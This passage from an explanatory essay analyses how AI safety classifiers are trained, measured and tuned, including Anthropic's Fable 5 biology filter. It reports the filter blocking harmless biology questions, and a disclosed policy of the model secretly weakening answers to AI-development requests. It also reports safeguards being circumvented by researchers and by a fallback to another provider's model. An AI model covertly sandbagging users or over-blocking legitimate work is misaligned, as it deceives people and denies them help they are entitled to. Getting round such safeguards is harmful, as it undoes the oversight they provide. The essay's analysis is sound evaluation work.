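The cause of this result is less certain. Heavy weights also make training noisier, because the loss then depends on a few examples. The usual rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By that rule, the roughly 64,000 training X-rays have an effective size of about 3,500 when pneumonia has a weight of 99. Autor and colleagues reject a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more efficient, because unweighted networks did worse than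 weighted ones when their outputs weren't corrected. But uncorrected outputs are fitted to the wrong objective, so they would do worse under either explanation. Noise could account for much of the gap in the table, and if it does, a larger number of harmful examples would shrink that gap.

Komisarenko reached a similar result with a different method. The thesis derives losses that exactly equal the expected cost when the costs are uncertain. Preliminary tests compared 63 of these losses on 99 cost-based measures, using six pairs of image classes with noise added to make the task harder. Training on the loss that matched a given measure rarely gave the best result, or even a competitive one. The most reliable loss overall concentrated its weight near a probability of one half. The classes were equally common, so the tests provide little evidence about thresholds near zero.

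### Older remedies for rare classes

Class weights can also lose their influence as a deep network trains, as Byrd and Lipton found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Once the network favors an example's correct class by large log odds *m*, the log loss is about e<sup>−*m*</sup>, and multiplying it by *k* has the same effect as lowering *m* by ln *k*. A weight of 99 is therefore equivalent to a shift of 4.6 in log odds, and a weight of a million to a shift of 13.8. A network that can fit every training example keeps increasing *m*, so this fixed shift matters less and less. Liu's class-weighted models fit this pattern, since the weights had hardly changed their outputs.

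*Logit adjustment*, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds the logarithm of each class's share to the model's raw outputs inside the training loss. The raw outputs then express how much more likely the input is under one class than another, whatever the class shares are. In a yes-or-no classifier with a free intercept, the intercept can fully absorb the added constant, so the model can represent the same set of functions, with the same loss on each. Logit adjustment therefore does during training what moving the threshold does afterward, and any improvement in ranking has to come from the path that training takes.

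*Focal loss* came out of object detection, where background vastly outnumbers objects. It multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model grows more confident in the right answer:

loss if harmful = −(1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup> log *p*,

loss if harmless = −*p*<sup>γ</sup> log(1 − *p*).

Focal loss with γ = 2 cuts the loss on a harmless exchange scored at 1% to a ten-thousandth of its former value, so millions of easy cases no longer outweigh the hard ones. Focal loss isn't proper, but Komisarenko shows that it splits into a proper loss and a fixed conversion that preserves the order of the scores. The conversion closely resembles temperature scaling, which multiplies all log odds by a constant. This helps explain why networks trained with focal loss often look well calibrated. Ordinary training makes deep networks overconfident, and focal loss makes their scores less extreme.

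That pull is dangerous near zero. For a tiny true probability *q*, the output with the lowest expected focal loss is about (*q*/(γ + 1))<sup>1/(γ + 1)</sup>. With γ = 2, an exchange with a true probability of one in a million gets a score of about 0.7%, and one with a true probability of 0.1% gets about 7%. An operator with R = 1,000 who applied the 0.1% cost threshold directly to these scores would flag anything with a true probability above three in a billion, which is presumably nearly all traffic. The right cutoff for these scores is about 7%. After the scores are converted to probabilities, the proper part of the loss has about a third of log loss's weight near zero and 22% of it at one half. It therefore weights probabilities much as log loss does, favoring the extremes over the middle by an extra factor of only 1.5.

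Tailoring the training loss should help most when the model is restrictive, as logistic regression is. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to predict medical risk after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. These models badly overestimated risk, and their AUROCs were no better than those of models fitted to the original data. Moving the decision threshold of the original-data models gave the same balance between misses and false alarms as resampling did. But performance at the strictest thresholds barely affects AUROC, so a gain confined to them might not have shown up.

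### Evidence from safety classifiers

Tests on safety classifiers are more directly relevant but less clean. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven open-weight language models. A language model labeled 3.7% of the responses harmful. The team fine-tuned five classifiers on the pairs and tried six ways of handling the class imbalance: standard cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. For each classifier, they kept the strategy with the highest recall on validation data.

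| Classifier | Winning strategy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard cross-entropy | 64% | 76% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 61% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 75% | 88% |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 58% | 76% |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 60% | 72% |

The results don't show whether weighting the loss improved the best classifier, Llama Guard. It was trained with a weighted loss, but Mishra and colleagues report test scores only for the winning strategies, so we can't compare it with Llama Guard trained with a standard loss. Recall is also a risky way to pick a strategy, because at a fixed cutoff anything that inflates the scores raises recall, even if the classifier doesn't rank examples any better. Four strategies won across five classifiers, which is about what one would expect if the choice made little difference.

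The test was also mild. Oversampling raised the harmful share to 20%, equivalent to a class weight of about 6.5. Llama Guard's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, more than ten times filter A's. At a base rate of one in a million, about one in 12,000 of its alerts would be real.

The clearest success for a weighted loss is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which uses a different kind of weight. Anthropic's linear probe gives a running score as the model writes, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probe toward 50% throughout the opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead weights each token's loss by the exponential of the probe's score at that token, so a token with log odds of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with log odds of −3.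 The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. The paper also averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a single spike does not dominate.

The ablation compared the variants on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither change missed the most attacks, either change alone reduced the misses, and the probe with both missed the fewest. Fixing the refusal rate is the right way to compare losses, because a probe can't do better just by scoring every exchange higher. But the result doesn't support class weighting, because the weights corrected a mismatch between labels and tokens, and the ablation did not vary how heavily the loss penalized misses relative to false alarms.

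Google DeepMind's practice is close to the threshold view. Kramár and colleagues applied their error weights only after training, to choose the thresholds and the best of 100 random starting points. Choosing the starting point this way lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.003, while replacing a simple averaging probe with the best architecture lowered it by 0.039. The training data mattered even more. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. The same design missed 1.3% when also trained on long prompts, but its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%, and training took 22 times as much compute.

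Weighting the training loss can't make up for missing examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The training data was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and most of the methods had to separate safe from malicious sequences without labels. When the data was 99% or 100% safe, no method that relied on it had an AUROC above 0.75. The one method that did better was trained on labeled examples of an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

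Canavan and colleagues did not test loss weights, which need labels. A class weight of a million has no effect if the training set contains no harmful examples, and if it contains only one, the model mostly learns to recognize that example. At a base rate of one in a million, a team has to write, generate or collect harmful examples separately.

### Where each side should win

For a large guard model, the better default is to train without explicitly weighting the loss and correct afterward. Such a model can fit many thresholds at once, harmful examples are scarce enough that heavy weights add noise, and the best controlled comparison favors this approach. Weighting is most likely to help a linear probe whose errors come from its limited form rather than a lack of data. Anthropic's probe may be one, since its developers used only about a quarter of their training exchanges and found that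 using more did not improve it.

An experiment on both kinds of classifier could settle whether weighting helps. Suppose a team has 10,000 harmful exchanges and 10 million harmless ones. At a base rate of one in a million, this mix has a *k* of about 1,000. Giving the harmful examples weights of 0.001, 0.1, 1, 10 and 1,000 would then vary *k* from 1 to a million. The team would train several copies at each weight, set each copy's threshold to flag 0.01% of a million new harmless exchanges, and compare recall on kinds of attack left out of training. The team wouldn't need any naturally occurring catastrophes. If two detectors disagreed on 6% of harmful cases, a test set of about 1,200 harmful cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in recall.

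If the threshold view is right, recall should be about the same at every weight. If tailoring works, the linear probe should do best when *k* is near the R that the operator's threshold implies, and the guard model should show little change. If Autor and colleagues' argument applies here, recall should peak near a weight of 1 whatever R is. To test whether a peak depends on *k* or on the weight itself, the team could repeat the experiment with only 100,000 of the harmless exchanges, which raises *k* a hundredfold at every weight. The best weight should then fall by a factor of 100 if tailoring is the cause, but stay the same if the cause is learning incentives or noise.

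## How small a probability or error rate can be measured

A team can compare two training losses using any large set of harmful examples. Judging whether a filter is good enough for live traffic is harder, because each way of handling unequal costs relies on numbers that are hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare. The cost threshold requires accurate probabilities at around 0.1% or 0.001%. A cost-aware score depends heavily on the few catastrophic exchanges. A false-alarm budget requires an estimate of recall at the maximum allowed false-alarm rate, and a worst-case test may produce only one or two failures, as Anthropic's red-teaming did.

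### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a filter makes no errors on *n* independent test cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*: after *n* cases without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is why setting a threshold for a 0.01% false-alarm cap takes about 30,000 harmless exchanges, even if none of them is flagged. Showing that recall is above 99.9% takes about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. A few errors raise these numbers quickly:

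| Errors in the test | Harmless cases to show a false-positive rate below 0.01% | Harmful cases to show recall above 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 10,500 |

A filter that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. With a true recall of 99.95%, it has a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 harmful cases. For an 80% chance, its recall would have to be about 99.993%.

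When a test finds some errors, the usual interval for the error rate is the exact binomial interval, which uses the same 2.5% cutoffs as the Poisson intervals for Anthropic's red-teaming failures. Ten errors in 10,000 cases give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. When the error rate is small, the interval's width relative to the error rate depends almost entirely on the number of errors, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 errors, however many cases the team has to run to find them.

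This many harmless cases are easy to collect, but collecting as many harmful ones is hard. At a base rate of one in a million, finding 3,000 catastrophes would take 3 billion exchanges. That is 300 days of traffic in the worked example, and someone would have to identify every catastrophe in it.

Checking calibration is also slow. Suppose a team wants to test whether exchanges scored at 0.1% really are harmful 0.1% of the time. Finding 40 harmful ones would give the rate to within about 30%, but reviewers would have to read 40,000 exchanges with that score to find them. At a score of 0.001%, they would have to read 4 million.

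### Two published error rates

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) built a classifier that separates conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In preliminary tests, it detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, had no false positives and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The tests used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

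These figures give a rough count of the harmless prompts. With no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones if the total was 300. Zero errors in 80 cases is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 3.6%, which is 36 times filter A's rate. The interval for recall runs from about 91% to 97%.

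Anthropic took the result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. On live traffic, however, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A later step that summarizes several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a larger sample of 5,000 conversations, but that is only about 19 extra refusals. If the filter simply added those 19 to the refusals the model would have made anyway, the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.23% to 0.59%, or 23,000 to 59,000 false alarms a day in the worked example. The sample was large enough to show that the rate was above 0.1%, but measuring it to within 10% would take about 100,000 conversations.

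Running the guarded and unguarded models on the same conversations avoids much of the noise that separate samples would add. If the unguarded model refused 1% of one sample of 5,000 conversations and the guarded model refused 1.38% of another, the interval for the rise would run from slightly below zero to 0.8 percentage points.

### When wrong labels outnumber catastrophes

All of these intervals assume that the labels are right. If reviewers mislabel one harmless exchange in 10,000 as catastrophic, a day of traffic in the worked example has about 1,000 false catastrophes and 10 real ones. The measured recall then mostly reflects how the filter treats the mislabeled exchanges:

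| Share of mislabeled exchanges the filter flags | Measured recall if true recall is 95% | Measured recall if the filter catches no catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 89.1% |

The second row shows the more dangerous case. It can arise when the labels come from a language model that makes the same mistakes as the filter. A useless filter then appears almost as good as an excellent one.

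Subtracting the expected number of wrong labels doesn't solve the problem, because to estimate a base rate of about one in a million this way, the team would have to know the labeling error rate to within about one in a million. Measuring an error rate of one in 10,000 that precisely takes about 380 million exchanges already known to be harmless.

A second review of the exchanges labeled catastrophic is far more practical, since there are only about 1,010 a day. If the second reviewers correct 99% of the wrong labels, about 10 harmless exchanges will still be labeled catastrophic, along with the 10 real catastrophes. This works only if the second reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes as the first, and it can't recover catastrophes that the first reviewers labeled harmless.

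Some cases have no agreed label. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases in which the same work could support medicine or weapons. In one, a grant application proposed finding the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable immune defenses. Deleting such a gene weakens the virus, but knowing which genes these are could also help someone preserve or enhance their function. Claude drafted the application in about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it.

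In another case, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The planned work could have helped vaccine research, and the case was investigated further partly because the work would take place at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about these exchanges without either being mistaken. A test set that includes such cases measures agreement with a policy on dual-use research as well as the ability to detect harm.

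### Why most harmful test cases are synthetic

Teams write or generate harmful examples partly because real ones are rare or confidential. For the nuclear classifier, the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could hand over real cases. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate the test.

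Synthetic cases let a team reach the sample sizes in the table above, but the measured recall applies only to the kinds of attack the generator produces. In the earlier example with four kinds of exchange, the best filter under a 0.1% cap had 89% recall, but it would have 100% on a synthetic test containing only explicit and disguised requests.

Generated cases also tend to resemble each other. Suppose a team creates 3,000 harmful prompts by rewording 30 originals 100 times each, and the filter treats all versions of an original alike. The test then has only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score shows only that recall is above about 90%, not 99.9%. Keeping whole families of prompts out of the training data helps, because the test then measures performance on ideas the classifier hasn't seen.

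Synthetic tests distort calibration more, because the test designer chooses the share of harmful cases. The odds formula can adjust the scores to a different base rate, but a synthetic test can't measure the real base rate, and the adjustment is valid only if synthetic and real cases look alike.

Synthetic tests are more useful for identifying bad filters than for showing that a filter is good. A filter that misses many simple, synthetic requests for weapons instructions is unlikely to do well against real attackers, but catching those requests is only weak evidence that it will catch harder ones.

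### A review of 133 million unfiltered exchanges

Anthropic ran an unusually large search for real misuse because of a long gap in the biology filters on its human feedback platforms. The search covered around 133 million exchanges by about 50,000 people. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message these people sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

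Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of those transcripts, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had potential dual uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

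At a base rate of one in a million, 133 million exchanges would contain about 133 catastrophic ones. Finding none looks like strong evidence of a much lower rate. If the count of zero is taken at face value, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 44 million exchanges.

That limit is too low, because exchanges from the same person aren't independent. If we count people instead, finding none among 50,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 17,000. If the same limit applied to a public service with 10 million users, up to 600 of them could be seeking help with a biological weapon.

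Both calculations also assume that Sonnet 5 would have flagged any misuse and that staff would have recognized it. If the search had 50% recall, the upper limits would double. Anthropic could estimate recall by checking what share of the known red-teaming transcripts the model flagged. But red teamers may be easier to spot than someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, and the model read only the human side of each conversation.

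Some misuse could also have been labeled as red-teaming. Staff sampled 30 of the 378 transcripts with that label. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been, at 95% confidence. This matters because Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have gotten a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

Contractors doing paid work are also unrepresentative of the public. They presumably didn't know the filters were off, so the gap would not have attracted people looking for an unguarded model. The review is reassuring about what happened on those platforms, but we can't use it to get the base rate for a service that anyone can join.

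A classifier's error rate can differ from that of the whole system. If 1% of harmful traffic never reaches the filter, the system's recall can't exceed 99%, however well the filter does in tests. Anthropic said the discovery of one such gap made it more likely that others exist. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) argues that someone who claims to have gotten past the classifiers may well have found a route around them instead of a jailbreak.

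### What misuse counts measure

Searches of live services produce very different totals depending on what they count. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025 for policy violations of every kind. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential, so 35 is not a count of concerning projects.

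Even an exact count of concerning projects would not provide a base rate. One researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. That work could count as one project, one account or thousands of exchanges. A team that sets R per exchange can't use a rate per project unless it knows how many exchanges a typical project involves.

Filters also change the rate of harmful requests a company observes. The bird flu researcher worked only with Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. The developer of the platform behind the chikungunya application built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. A well-guarded model can therefore receive fewer harmful requests even if just as many people are seeking help.

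### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Evaluators can learn more from each test question by asking it repeatedly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

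Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict risks at a larger scale. Their method estimates the chance of a harmful answer to each test question, takes the ten riskiest questions, and extends the trend to the riskiest question in a much larger set. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n*. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Here is an invented example with a factor of 0.75:

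| Number of questions | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 79 |

A test of 1,000 questions could supply the first two rows, and the forecast would supply the rest.

The team tested this on generated requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is much faster than sampling many answers. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the tests of the riskiest request, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error in those tests was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34%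 of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A tenfold error in a forecast can change a decision. If the true probability is 0.05% and the forecast is 0.5%, operators with R between about 200 and 2,000 would act on the forecast but would not act if they knew the true probability. The forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for setting a threshold.

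Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, and did not test what happens when users change or attackers adapt. Their larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. In the worked example, a single day's traffic is 10,000 times the size of the 1,000-question test set.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Importance sampling* makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. If an altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth. For *k* answers *x*<sub>i</sub> from the altered model, the estimated probability of harm is

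(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *P*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*A*(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *P* and *A* are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on the language model that judges the answers. With more samples, the estimate approaches the rate at which the judge would label the original model's answers harmful. If the judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, more sampling will not reveal a true rate of one in a million.

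Small changes in wording can affect an estimate more than sampling error does. Another model reworded 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates for 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst-case risk in the remaining 70% well, but both groups contained versions of the same questions.

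In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied even smaller probabilities in models with one, two or four layers. They tried to estimate how often random text would lead a model to output a particular next token, with true rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, while Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many runs, so the smallest "true" rates are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

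Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find inputs that cause the rare output. The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. One such method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling, and it can work when a search finds no examples of the rare output. A safety team would need a similar method to estimate how often a filter misses attacks that its red teamers haven't discovered.

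Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a proper but asymmetric rule. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the loss is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using the known answers, which nobody would have in a real deployment.

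*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces Wu and Hilton's loss with a family of proper scores that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. The scores weight each threshold *c* by (*c* + ε)<sup>−α</sup>, where ε is a tiny constant. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes tenfold underestimates and overestimates equally.

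The paper also proposes a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. At each step, the estimator keeps the activations that pass and generates new ones nearby. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

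## Who sets the price of a false alarm

For most deployed filters, the company running the AI system decides how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, usually without stating a number. The biology filter on Claude Fable 5 is unusually well documented because Anthropic explained its reasons and changed the filter in public.

### Almost all biology, rerouted

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model's new filter covered most requests about biology and chemistry and sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Filters on Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company broadened the filter because well-resourced attackers might seek help with dangerous research and AI models had become better at real scientific tasks. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says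 that without safeguards, the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new biological weapon.

Anthropic also wanted to launch sooner, so it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision. It later explained that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

That average probably understates how often the filter affected people who work with biology. Silicon Canals recounts tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which Fable 5 rerouted the question "What are mitochondria". A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the filter fired on essentially the first turn of new coding sessions.

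In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology, and none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. A filter that ranked topics well but had a very low threshold should have blocked virology at least as often as school biology. This is weak evidence of poor ranking, because if the four unblocked questions had been scattered at random across the two subjects, all four would have been in virology about 5% of the time.

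### A filter that users could not see

Another safeguard caused more anger. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to requests for help building frontier language models, without notifying users. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 exchanges a day in the worked example. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how severe that risk was.

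Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic soon apologized and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model.

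A hidden false alarm is worse for the user than a visible one, because the user may rely on the weakened answer and has no reason to appeal or try another model. Hidden false alarms may also bring the provider fewer complaints. But Anthropic warned, in a post copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

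On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had gotten around its cyber safeguards. The researchers had used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

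### Why the reroutes fell

A company can reduce reroutes by raising the threshold on the same classifier, but this never adds catches and may lose some. Training a classifier that ranks requests better can remove false alarms without losing any catches. The company can also decide to allow some requests it used to block, which reduces reroutes even if the classifier is no more accurate.

In August, Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology reroutes by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten its rules for allowed and blocked content, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Its diagram shows the boundary moving toward more harmful content, and the caption describes the classifier as more discerning, so the update apparently both loosened the boundary and improved the ranking. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design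 still went to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave no figure for recall, saying only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from better ranking and how much from accepting more misses. The 85% first referred to all biology reroutes, but a month later Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

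The September update to the cyber filter came with more evidence. Anthropic told users of its coding agent to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because of a change in scope that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports fewer blocks on purely defensive work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities, and about the same resistance to an automated attacker as before. The filter "fully saturated" a test of harmful cyber requests, meaning it flagged all or nearly all of them.

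Together, these results suggest that the cyber classifier improved, although a classifier can lose a little recall and still get a perfect score. The system card has no matching section on how well the biology filter covers harmful requests.

### When a broader filter pays

Switching from filter B to filter A paid only if R exceeded 6,000, the number of extra false alarms per extra catch. The same comparison works for any broader filter. If *F* is a filter's daily false alarms and *M* its daily misses, a broad filter costs less than a narrow one when

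*F*<sub>broad</sub> + R*M*<sub>broad</sub> < *F*<sub>narrow</sub> + R*M*<sub>narrow</sub>.

that is, when

R > (*F*<sub>broad</sub> − *F*<sub>narrow</sub>)/(*M*<sub>narrow</sub> − *M*<sub>broad</sub>).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each day a service receives 300,000 harmless exchanges about biology and four that would help someone build a biological weapon:

| Filter | False alarms | Catches | Misses | Cost at R = 200,000 |
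|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 800,000 |
| Narrow | 3,000 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 163,000 |
| Broad | 300,000 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 308,000 |

Switching from the narrow filter to the broad one adds 297,000 false alarms and 0.76 catches, so it is worthwhile only if R is above about 391,000. Compared with no filter, the broad filter is worthwhile once R passes about 76,000. An operator with R = 200,000 who made only the second comparison would approve the broad filter, even though the narrow one would result in about half the total loss.

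Anthropic compared its broad filter with a delayed launch. The broad filter looks very good in that comparison, because a delay withholds the model from everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. But the comparison leaves out a third option, launching immediately with a narrow filter. In this example, ruling out that option amounts to assuming that R is above 391,000.

The same test shows why the missing recall figure matters. Suppose an update cuts the broad filter's false alarms by 85%, from 300,000 to 45,000 a day:

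| Recall after the update | Extra misses per day | The update pays if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (unchanged) | 0 | no limit |
| 95% | 0.16 | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.36 | 710,000 |

An operator with R = 1 million should accept the update if recall falls to 95% and reject it if recall falls to 90%, even though users would see the same drop in reroutes in both cases.

### Making each false alarm cheaper

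A provider can also make a broad filter worthwhile by reducing the harm each false alarm does. When Anthropic reroutes a request, the user still gets an answer from a capable model, which Anthropic argues is far better than a refusal.

Suppose R is 100,000 when the filter refuses requests. If rerouting a request to a weaker model does only a fifth as much harm to a legitimate user, R rises to 500,000. But an attacker also gets the weaker model's answer. If rerouting therefore averts only 90% of the harm that refusing would, R is 450,000. That is still above 391,000, so the broad filter in the example would be worth using if it rerouted requests, but not if it refused them.

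How much a reroute reduces the harm from a false alarm depends on how the product handles it. At launch, software calling Fable 5 through Anthropic's API received a refusal by default, and developers had to set up the fallback themselves. In the anonymous test, which used Claude Code, a block produced an error that could halt a larger automated job. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reports complaints that sessions stopped partway through a task. By August, biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. A better fallback reduces the harm from a false alarm, but it also gives more help to an attacker whom the filter catches.

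Verified access also lowers the average harm of a false alarm, by exempting the people whom false alarms hurt most. Suppose 1% of the 300,000 daily false alarms affect professional biologists, and each of these does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The total harm equals that of 447,000 ordinary false alarms. Exempting the professionals removes only 1% of the false alarms but 34% of the harm. The benefit shrinks if attackers can pass the vetting or steal a verified account.

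Anthropic planned such a program at launch, but in August it had only just enrolled the first participants in an access program developed with the US government, and it still limited most biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic now invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for adjusted safeguards in biology or cybersecurity.

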